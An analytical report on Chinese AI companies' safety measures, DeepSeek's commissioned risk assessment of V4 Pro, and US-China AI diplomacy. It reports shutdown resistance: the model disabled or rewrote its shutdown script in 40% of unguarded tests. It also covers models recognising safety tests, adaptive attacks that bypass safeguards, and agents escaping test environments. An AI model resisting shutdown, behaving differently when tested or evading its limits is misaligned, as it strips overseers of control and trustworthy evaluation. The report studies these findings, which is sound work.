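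The order of Tencent's releases makes its limits on training data less effective. *Tencent Releases and Open-Sources Tencent Hy4 preview* (2026) reports that the company published an earlier version on 28 August, with 770 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) gives the same size for the final model, whose weights were still unpublished on 5 November. If the preview's training data did not have the same limits, people who want a less restricted model can keep using the preview. A company that wants to avoid releasing a model with a dangerous ability has to test its previews as carefully as its final versions.

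Tencent published no figure comparable to Moonshot's 90.5% and 81.0% at the launch, so it is hard to tell whether the limits on training data changed what Hy4 can do or only slightly reduced the amount of data it was trained on.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed, according to Thorbecke. A closed release keeps all the safeguards under the company's control. This decision offered the most protection of the four, but it is the weakest evidence of concern about catastrophic risk because Alibaba had good commercial reasons to make it anyway.

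When a developer publishes a model's weights, other cloud companies can host it and sell access. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so giving away its best model would help its competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to Kimi K3 after others begin hosting it. An open release also brings attention, which a young company like Moonshot needs more than Alibaba does.

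Safety would be a convincing explanation for Alibaba's decision if the company published evidence that the stronger version had crossed a danger threshold, and then kept it closed even when customers asked for the weights. As things stand, Alibaba could have made the same decision without considering the risk.

### The argument over open weights

Chinese developers dispute that openness is mainly a danger. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that security specialists rarely look at. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes Guillermo Rauch, head of the American web company Vercel, who expected GLM-5.3's low price to make it "a boon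 for defensive security work".

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Investigating an attack can require asking a model the same questions as planning one. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because of the same permissiveness that CAISI found three weeks after the model's release.

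OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this problem by letting organisations register for access to their most capable hacking models. This gives known defenders the tools without giving them to everyone, but it helps only if a defender has access before an emergency. The companies also decide who counts as a defender, and a Chinese hospital or power company has little reason to trust that arrangement.

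OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it benefits if customers believe this. But there was independent evidence of misuse. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government that August.

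DeepLearning.AI suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, citing the tests in which Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a target. That was a reasonable view of K3, but it doesn't establish how great a threat later models pose. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for K3. The British institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws, so the case for open release weakens as the gap narrows.

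Cornelißen argues for calm on different grounds, saying that an attacker who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also afford $20 for access to a closed model. The price comparison is correct, but Cornelißen also notes that no provider can block a self-hosted model, which is worth much more than $20 to a serious attacker.

The claim that openness allows inspection is partly right. Scientific American notes that a developer can publish a model's weights while leaving its data and history obscure, so users may not know what it learned or whether it has hidden flaws. Open weights still allow independent testing. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and publish unflattering results without asking Z.ai, but outsiders can test Alibaba's closed model only if the company gives them access.

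On the whole, the Chinese companies' case for publishing their models is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is much weaker for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can sometimes do within days. The companies' arguments are almost entirely about software, and they don't justify publishing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

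### Commitments, regulators and foreign customers

None of the four companies appears to have presented these steps as fulfilling an earlier commitment, though they could have. Signatories of the December 2024 Commitments promised "appropriate" measures for open releases, and delaying weights or removing data would be a good example. Z.ai had also promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, but it delayed GLM-5.3 without saying what threshold the model had reached or what result would have stopped the release.

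Moonshot's record suggests that the pledges had little direct effect, and that signing them does not reliably predict what a company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. Moonshot is not known to have signed either the December commitments or the Seoul text, yet it made the clearest change to a model and published the most informative measurement of it.

The companies did not credit regulators either. In the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws, so the proposal may have influenced Moonshot. AsiaOne mentions the proposal but doesn't report that Moonshot acted because of it. Moonshot had to train the altered model and a comparison version before the announcement, which would normally take longer than a week. It may have known what officials were planning, and the proposal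 gives other Chinese developers a reason to do something similar.

Pressure also came from Washington, where the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, Axios reported in August. A Chinese company with American users would want to avoid a ban, and Vercel's quick welcome shows that Z.ai had such users. But no company said a foreign customer had asked for a delay or for weaker hacking abilities. Thorbecke attributes the recent changes to debates abroad and growing pressure from Chinese officials, which is plausible as a general explanation but doesn't show why any particular company changed its approach.

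Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all named cyberattacks as a risk, and Tencent also named biological risks. Cyberattacks threaten the companies' own customers and the Chinese state, and developers can measure hacking skills with existing tests. None of the three said it had changed or delayed a model because of loss of control, even though Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a British test environment two months before Moonshot announced its successor. DeepSeek did pay for an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, but it is not known to have changed the model as a result.

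## DeepSeek's commissioned risk assessment of V4 Pro

On 25 November 2026 Concordia AI published an 84-page assessment of V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's flagship model. DeepSeek paid for the assessment and gave up control over what Concordia published. It had reportedly tested earlier models for dangerous abilities itself and kept the results private. The assessment is the most detailed public test of a Chinese model by a Chinese evaluator, and some of the results were embarrassing. When run without guardrails, the model disabled its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases.

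### Terms and access

DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI writes that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results without DeepSeek's involvement. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI is the only source for these terms, since DeepSeek did not respond to the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment.

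Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the assessment included 36 evaluations, of which 16 tested what the model can do, 13 tested how it tends to behave and seven tested how well it resists attacks. They cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

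The testers had "black-box" access, meaning they sent the model requests through an interface and studied its responses without examining or changing the model itself. They tested one version with guardrails, similar to what DeepSeek's own customers use, and one without, similar to a downloaded copy.

An unguarded model still has whatever refusals it learned in training, though, so it is not the worst case. Concordia AI recommends harmful retraining as a test in its own guide for open models, but black-box testers can't do that. The unguarded results therefore give a fair idea of what an ordinary user of a downloaded copy would see, but they probably understate what a skilled attacker could get out of the model.

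### Dangerous abilities

V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas. Concordia AI was most concerned about cyberattacks and biology.

In cybersecurity, the model can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. According to Le Monde Informatique, it struggled most in long, complex scenarios with many steps. These limits are more reassuring about fully automated attacks than about a criminal who plans the attack and uses the model only for the parts it does well.

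In biology, the model beat human baselines on some benchmarks. It may reduce the knowledge a person needs for tasks with both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as fixing a failed laboratory experiment or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The results don't establish that it could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon, but an attacker may need help only at the stage where they are stuck. The model also has extensive knowledge of chemistry, although it fell short of the strongest models in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

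The August version's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than the April version did, but still clearly less often than the other models. In the loss-of-control tests, it showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

Independent testers have also placed DeepSeek's models behind the leaders. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American testing centre's estimate of an eight-month gap for the April version. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. CAISI fixed its main set of benchmarks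 before it saw any results, and V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

Concordia AI's comparison models were also no longer the newest when the assessment came out, as OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro. V4 Pro 0813 was therefore probably further behind the frontier by late November than the comparison suggests. However, Concordia AI warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

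### Resistance to shutdown

In the September version of its risk framework, TC260 described models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, but it relied on industry reports. Concordia AI measured this behaviour in V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test. The model could reach the file that was meant to shut it down when it finished its work. The version without guardrails disabled this script in 40% of relevant cases. In one of them, it replaced the script with a message that the shutdown had been suppressed and carried on working. With guardrails, the rate was 12%.

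These are shares of test cases designed to provoke the behaviour, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how many users would have trouble turning the model off. Faisal points out that the public summary gives neither the number of cases nor the permissions the model had. The permissions matter because an operator who keeps the off switch on a separate machine, where the model can't edit it, has much less to fear from this behaviour.

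The researchers also caution against reading the result as evidence of intent. A model rewarded in training for completing tasks may treat any interruption as an obstacle without having anything like a wish to survive. People need to be able to stop a system whatever its reasons for continuing, so the practical problem is much the same.

The 40% figure is therefore evidence of a bad tendency in a model that seems unable to do much with it. The tendency would be more dangerous in a successor that was better at copying itself and hiding its actions. OpenAI's o3 also sometimes resisted shutdown in the experiment that CAICT cited, so the tendency is not unique to Chinese models.

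In October, a second Chinese evaluator, Fangcun AI, found similar behaviour in DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash. Fangcun tested the model without funding or special access from DeepSeek and found it safer than earlier V4 models but still liable to disable shutdown software, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Concordia AI's result is therefore unlikely to be just an accident of its own test design.

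### Safeguards under deliberate attack

Concordia AI also tested V4 Pro 0813 against attackers who change their approach whenever the model refuses. The model's safety scores, out of 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points depending on the area. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The summary doesn't match each loss with its gain, but the ranges allow a rough calculation if the losses are for the unguarded model. In the area where guardrails helped least, they restored 18.2 points after a loss of at least 40 or so, so at least 20 points of safety were still missing with the guardrails on. In biology, they restored 47.3 points, which may have been most or all of the loss.

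In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open models. This is good news for companies that use DeepSeek's own service, but companies that run their own copy benefit only if they add guardrails themselves.

Other testers had already found the model's built-in protections weak. Stan mentions a stress test in which FAR.AI, an American research group, called them brittle across high-risk areas. Neo Research, a small AI safety laboratory in Singapore, found in June that a publicly known, three-year-old trick bypassed the April version's protections. The same trick did not work on models from Alibaba and Moonshot.

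Concordia AI judged the August version substantially safer than the April one. That improvement does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker has little reason to switch from the April weights unless the August version is much more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. Models increasingly detect when a situation looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Concordia AI often saw signs of this in V4 Pro 0813 on well-known benchmarks, including the shutdown test. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of unguarded runs of that test.

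The model still resisted shutdown in many of those runs, so noticing the test evidently did not reliably make it behave well. If the 80% and the 40% describe the same set of runs, at least half of the resistance occurred in runs where the model had shown signs of recognising the test.

It is hard to tell whether this makes the 40% too high or too low. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the true rate in ordinary use could be higher. If it treats an obvious test as a puzzle or a piece of fiction, in which rewriting the script does no harm, the true rate could be lower. Comparing the runs with and without signs of recognition would help, but a model can recognise a test without leaving a sign. Concordia AI seems right to treat its finding as an early warning and to say that the scores are not a direct guide to real-world behaviour.

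Neo Research's work in June suggests the problem is general. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens a model's goals or continued operation. The score is meant to measure how often a model recognised the scenario as a test and adjusted its answers.

| Model | Evaluation awareness in Neo Research's test |
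|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| Zhipu's GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro (April version) | 17% |

An American model had the highest score, so the results don't suggest that Chinese developers in particular train their models to cheat. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so it is not to the company's credit. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it could recognise the scenario as a test of its alignment but did not consistently act on this. If they are right, recognition should become more common as DeepSeek's models improve. The 80% that Concordia AI found in the August version is consistent with this, but the two laboratories used different tests and measures, so the figures don't show how much recognition increased between the versions.

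The problem also affects regulators. China's registration system relies on questioning a chatbot before launch, and The Next Web notes that this assumes the model will behave the same way afterwards.

Concordia AI checked for two other distortions. A model might look less capable than it is if it refuses a dangerous task in an ability test, or more capable if it finds a shortcut, such as looking up the answer. The testers saw some tendency to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, but found few exact shortcuts. They also checked whether the benchmark questions had leaked into the model's training data. The rest of the assessment is more credible because Concordia AI reported its doubts about its own tests.

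### Three months after release

NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives 13 August as the day the weights went online, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Concordia AI published its findings 15 weeks later, too late to affect the decision to release. One of the comparison models, GLM-5.3, was not announced until the day after V4 Pro 0813 came out.

Tencent had outside testing done at an earlier stage than DeepSeek. According to Stan, it worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test Hy4 before release, which in principle gave it a chance to fix or withhold the model. However, DeepSeek gave its evaluator final say over the published findings. The best arrangement would combine testing before release with giving the evaluator final say, but no Chinese developer is known to have done this yet.

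Although the test came after the model's release, it is still useful to companies that run their own copies, which now know that they need to add guardrails and keep the off switch out of the model's reach. DeepSeek can also use the results when it trains the next version. But publishing an embarrassing result after release doesn't show that DeepSeek would have withheld the model because of it.

### Concordia AI's independence

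DeepSeek paid for the assessment and chose both the evaluator and the model. A fixed fee removes the incentive to please DeepSeek in this one assessment, but an evaluator that depends on customers still has a reason not to put them off. Concordia AI could hope to be hired again by DeepSeek, or by other developers who are watching how it treats its clients.

Concordia AI also sells consulting, co-wrote the Shanghai framework and belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety. It wrote the guide for open models with Z.ai staff, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. It is also one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety. Concordia therefore benefits if foreigners believe that Chinese developers are becoming more serious about safety, and an assessment commissioned by DeepSeek is itself evidence for that belief.

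However, Concordia AI has a reputation abroad to lose. Two of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng and Jonathan Lee, served in the secretariat of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety, alongside Singaporean officials and a member of the Future of Life Institute. The European AI Office also chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. The invitation means that European officials considered its experience relevant, though it is not accreditation.

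The best reason to trust the assessment is that its main findings match those of testers whom DeepSeek did not pay. Fangcun AI also found both resistance to shutdown and progress, FAR.AI found weak safeguards, and CAISI placed DeepSeek behind the frontier. These testers used different versions and methods, so their results don't confirm any particular number. Concordia AI listed the 40% figure among its key findings, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had wanted to flatter its client. The favourable conclusions, such as the comparison with other open models when guardrails are on, deserve more caution until someone else repeats the tests.

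The terms are also good by international standards. The Future of Life Institute had found in July that almost no developer anywhere had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December, eight days after the assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the summary refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek's policy applies to its own releases, whereas the advice that Z.ai's staff helped write was for developers in general. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul Commitments, but the Chinese companies that did are not known to have produced a document of this kind.

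The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Compared with existing models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
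| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, plus committee approval |

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that candidates for open release must undergo tests without the service's safeguards. This requirement addresses the weakness Concordia AI had just measured. DeepSeek probably began work on the policy before the assessment came out, since eight days is a short time to write a policy and set up a committee. The assessment may therefore have been part of the same plan.

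程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek also promises to summarise the evaluations, including outside ones, in each model card and give its reasons for release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, outsiders will have safety results on launch day, which Chinese developers have rarely provided.

Much still depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. It sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

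Another weakness of the tiers is that they measure a model against its competitors. If the strongest open model is already too dangerous, a slightly weaker one still counts as L1 and needs no analysis against the red lines. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open models in every area. By that comparison it would count as L1, and DeepSeek could have published its weights after an ordinary safety assessment, without asking the ethics committee about the model's resistance to shutdown.

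## AI safety in China's diplomacy and the argument over motives

DeepSeek published its risk policy two weeks after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, and about two weeks before they were due to meet again in Miami. By then their governments regularly discussed AI, so a Chinese safety measure could serve a diplomatic purpose as well as a technical one. The talks have produced an official dialogue and a promise to warn each other of serious incidents, but no limits on what either country may build.

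### July 2025 to May 2026

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 proposals include safety measures such as emergency response, sharing information about threats, safety guidelines for open-source communities, and shared testing platforms whose results other countries would accept. The plan gives the United Nations the leading role. However, Concordia AI notes that the plan appeared under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and that no agency was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

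At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. It would promote innovation, help poorer countries catch up in AI and coordinate governance. More than 30 countries and international organisations attended a ministerial meeting there, but the meeting had no immediate result. A year later, 29 countries founded the organisation, with a programme mostly about using AI. The other Shanghai initiative, which had more to do with catastrophic risk, gained no members.

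Official talks with the United States had stalled by then. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a first round in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the second round never took place.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, but neither side fully disclosed the agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary and representative in the planned dialogue, said the main aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments can easily accept this aim because it doesn't require either to restrain itself. It is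 harder to reconcile with the open weights that Chinese companies continued to publish.

### Xi's speech and the meetings with Trump

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The Politburo had listed nearly the same measures at its study session in April 2025. The speech therefore added little to the policy, but it showed a foreign audience that China's leader backed it.

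The first round of the new dialogue took place in September at trade talks in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson listed the dialogue alongside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Putting AI safety on the same agenda as economic bargaining gave it high-level attention but also made it easier to trade away.

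Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two countries agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Without a definition, a government could decide that it had no duty to report an event like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems.

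The White House said both countries had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) refers to AI throughout. The two accounts match on the substance, including the November round and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

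Both governments quickly set out their differences. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that China was willing to keep talking but favoured the UN as the main channel.

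On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected their next meeting to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could have connected American testers with the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, which have had little official contact with them.

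The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less than that. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article does not mention testing, the incident channel or the round of dialogue due that month, and it is unclear whether that round took place. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the regional summit in Shenzhen to oppose global rules that could stifle AI.

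After returning home, Bessent also said that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the leaders extended the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government had explained how it would work. Thorbecke called it the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

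Three days before the meeting, the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to the Fudan article, chips were the most practical test of both countries' sincerity in the AI talks. Neither country had done much to meet that test, though a country can refuse to sell chips to a rival and still want to prevent a catastrophe.

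### The reply to Anthropic's pacing proposal

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowing of the most advanced AI development, which he said would require China's cooperation. On 14 September Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (quoted in Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

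The reply matters in the American debate because Guo seemed to confirm the last step of an argument that Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears: America should slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. However, the reply is poor evidence that China's leaders don't fear AI, because they had good reasons to refuse whether or not they feared it.

Amodei also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and supported continued export controls on chips. Even a Chinese government terrified of losing control of AI would have seen this as a plan to keep China permanently behind. The News International quotes Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia as saying that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't jeopardise it after years of catching up. The proposal also came from a company that could not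 bind its own government. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" at around the same time, so Beijing had no offer from the US government to reject.

The refusal is only weak evidence about whether the Chinese government is frightened. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frightened government would refuse such a proposal nine times out of ten, and an unconcerned one would always refuse. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance that the government is frightened only from 50% to about 47%.

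Guo didn't deny the danger in his reply either. Within days, TC260 published version 3.0 of the governance framework, with its warning about self-accelerating AI. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

China's failure to make a counteroffer is more informative than its refusal. It could have proposed a slowdown on equal terms, or one in exchange for chips. Either offer would have been good propaganda, since Washington would probably have said no. A government that expected to lose control of AI within a few years would have had strong reasons to try. China apparently did not, which suggests that its leaders see the danger as real but not urgent, or that they value catching up more. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that American experts treat each new development as a sign of whether human-level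 AI is near, while China's political leaders have not been drawn to the conclusion that it is.

### Shared concern

MIRI's memo cites Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI risks. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition among countries. Both spoke before the current talks began, so Chinese officials did not start raising AI risks for Trump's benefit.

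But nearly all the official statements in the memo were meant for foreign audiences, and a government that only wanted to look responsible would have said much the same. MIRI also has a stake in the question, because a worldwide halt would be impossible without China. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 is better evidence of concern among China's leaders, since the journal's main readers are party officials. Worried scientists' access to the leadership is also better evidence. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

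Agreement among scientists across borders is well established. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, signed the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025 alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying. The statement said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements from the same series of meetings had mostly described such dangers as future ones. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, also signed, but StepFun has not joined the December 2024 Commitments, which suggests that a founder's signature on a scientific statement doesn't commit the company to much.

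If companies and officials share the concern, one would expect them to sometimes act without a foreign audience, make some sacrifices and respond when the evidence gets worse. Several events fit that expectation. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities without disclosing it. Moonshot made a model worse at hacking and published a figure showing how small the change was. TC260 expanded its framework to cover models that resist shutdown after reports of such behaviour accumulated. Thorbecke also mentions a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic elements of loss of control, as well as recent plans by Chinese officials for a law covering AI's whole life cycle.

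China's binding rules still do not require a test of whether chatbots help with biological weapons, two years after TC260 first wrote about that risk. China already tests every public chatbot before release, so it could add this test more easily than almost any other country. Its absence is the best evidence that preventing catastrophe, even where concern about it is sincere, is not yet a priority for the state.

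### Diplomatic standing

The doubts raised by Carnegie Endowment researchers centre on CnAISDA, which was created to represent China abroad. Continuing their argument in AI Frontiers, they describe it as more a platform for engagement than a system for supervising developers. They also note that Chinese leaders were promoting international cooperation when leading American officials had become sceptical of it. China could therefore look like the more responsible power while giving up little.

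Some Chinese commentators value safety talks with the United States partly as recognition of China's strength. The Fudan article treats the May talks as the first public American acknowledgement that China is an equal competitor in AI. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that July.

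If China's main motive is international standing, its safety measures should appear at summits, address foreign audiences and require little sacrifice. CnAISDA's launch in Paris fits this pattern almost perfectly. The Action Plan also fits, since it offered the world an alternative to the Trump administration's AI plan.

Prestige is a weaker explanation for technical measures with a mostly Chinese audience, such as TC260's working group on AI safety, which few foreigners will ever hear of. DeepSeek's assessment did have a foreign audience, but a company seeking only prestige is unlikely to have paid for a report it could not control, unless it expected admiration for its openness to outweigh any embarrassing results.

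### Party control

In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers the harsher explanation that Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control and is not about safety in the Western sense. He points to rules that require AI to reflect socialist values and that give the authorities access to a model's data and parameters. Version 2.0 of the governance framework also counts challenges to the existing social order among its safety risks.

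If this view is right, China should regulate most strictly where AI threatens the party, and it largely does. Rules on political content are binding, while those on weapons and loss of control are mostly guidance. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also put political security first in his list of AI risks. But Remler leaves out the same framework's warnings about loss of control and biological weapons, which are of no use for censorship.

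Open weights are also hard to reconcile with the view that the party wants control above all, because users can remove a model's political censorship. Remler answers that the spread of Chinese models extends the party's reach by carrying its ideology abroad and making other countries dependent. That may be true, but if both restricting models and giving them away are signs of party control, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the explanation.

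Thorbecke starts from the same premise and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that a leadership obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its grip on power. The party would then be sincerely concerned about losing control of AI, though not necessarily about every other catastrophic risk. If this is right, the authorities would act faster on AI agents than on biology, which is roughly what happened in 2026, when they issued joint guidelines for agents but no comparable rules on hazardous biological knowledge. CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of loss of control in November 2025 fits less well, but it came before agents spread widely in China.

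Remler's report deals more broadly with the danger Chinese models pose to the United States, whatever their developers intend. He examines seven companies and finds that their models can already contribute to cyberattacks. He also cites a test in which agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He wants the commerce department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late.

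That recommendation makes sense under any of these explanations, because a model's ability to help an attacker doesn't depend on why its developer tested it. Remler also points out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so even a sincere company may be unable to keep a dangerous model from the state. A pledge by DeepSeek to withhold weights from the public would still reduce the risk from terrorists and criminals, but it wouldn't cover the Chinese army's access to them.

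### Commercial motives

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's interviewees, believes Chinese companies are more serious about building human-level AI than most people think. He describes them as fast followers that see American companies working on the hard problems of alignment and security, and expect to benefit from the results without doing all the work themselves.

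A company that thinks this way would be likely to adopt safety measures late and when they require little sacrifice, and to judge danger by what the leaders have already released. The last prediction fits Moonshot and DeepSeek well, since both compare a new model with their competitors' models. In effect, they treat a competitor's release as evidence of how much danger the world can tolerate, so a follower can always defend its own release by pointing to an earlier one.

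Copied safeguards work poorly in open models, though, because users can remove them. American companies that keep their best models closed have less reason to solve this problem, so the developers following them will have to do much of that work themselves.

Commercial motives explain Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship model closed better than concern about safety does. They can also explain parts of the other companies' decisions, since banks and foreign customers may prefer a supplier that publishes its tests. But they don't explain why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking, which no customer is known to have requested. They also don't apply to the foreign ministry and TC260, which want Chinese industry to do well but have no models to sell.

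### Safety measures and summit dates

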